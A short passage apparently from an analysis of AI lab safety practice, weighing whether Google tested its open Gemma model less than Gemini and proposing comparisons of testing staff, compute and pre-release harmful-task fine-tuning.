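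This is a brief remark by researchers at a competitor, and it doesn't establish what other tests Google ran or compare Gemma with Gemini. Even if Google tested Gemma less, that might be because a smaller, weaker model can do less damage and so needs fewer tests for catastrophic risks.

Researchers could usefully compare how many staff and how much computing time Google gave to testing a Gemma and a Gemini model of similar ability, released at about the same time. They could also check whether Google tested Gemma by training it for harmful tasks before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. If Google did less testing on the open model and cited outside testers as the reason, that would be much stronger evidence that community oversight replaced internal safety work than anything in the table of closures.
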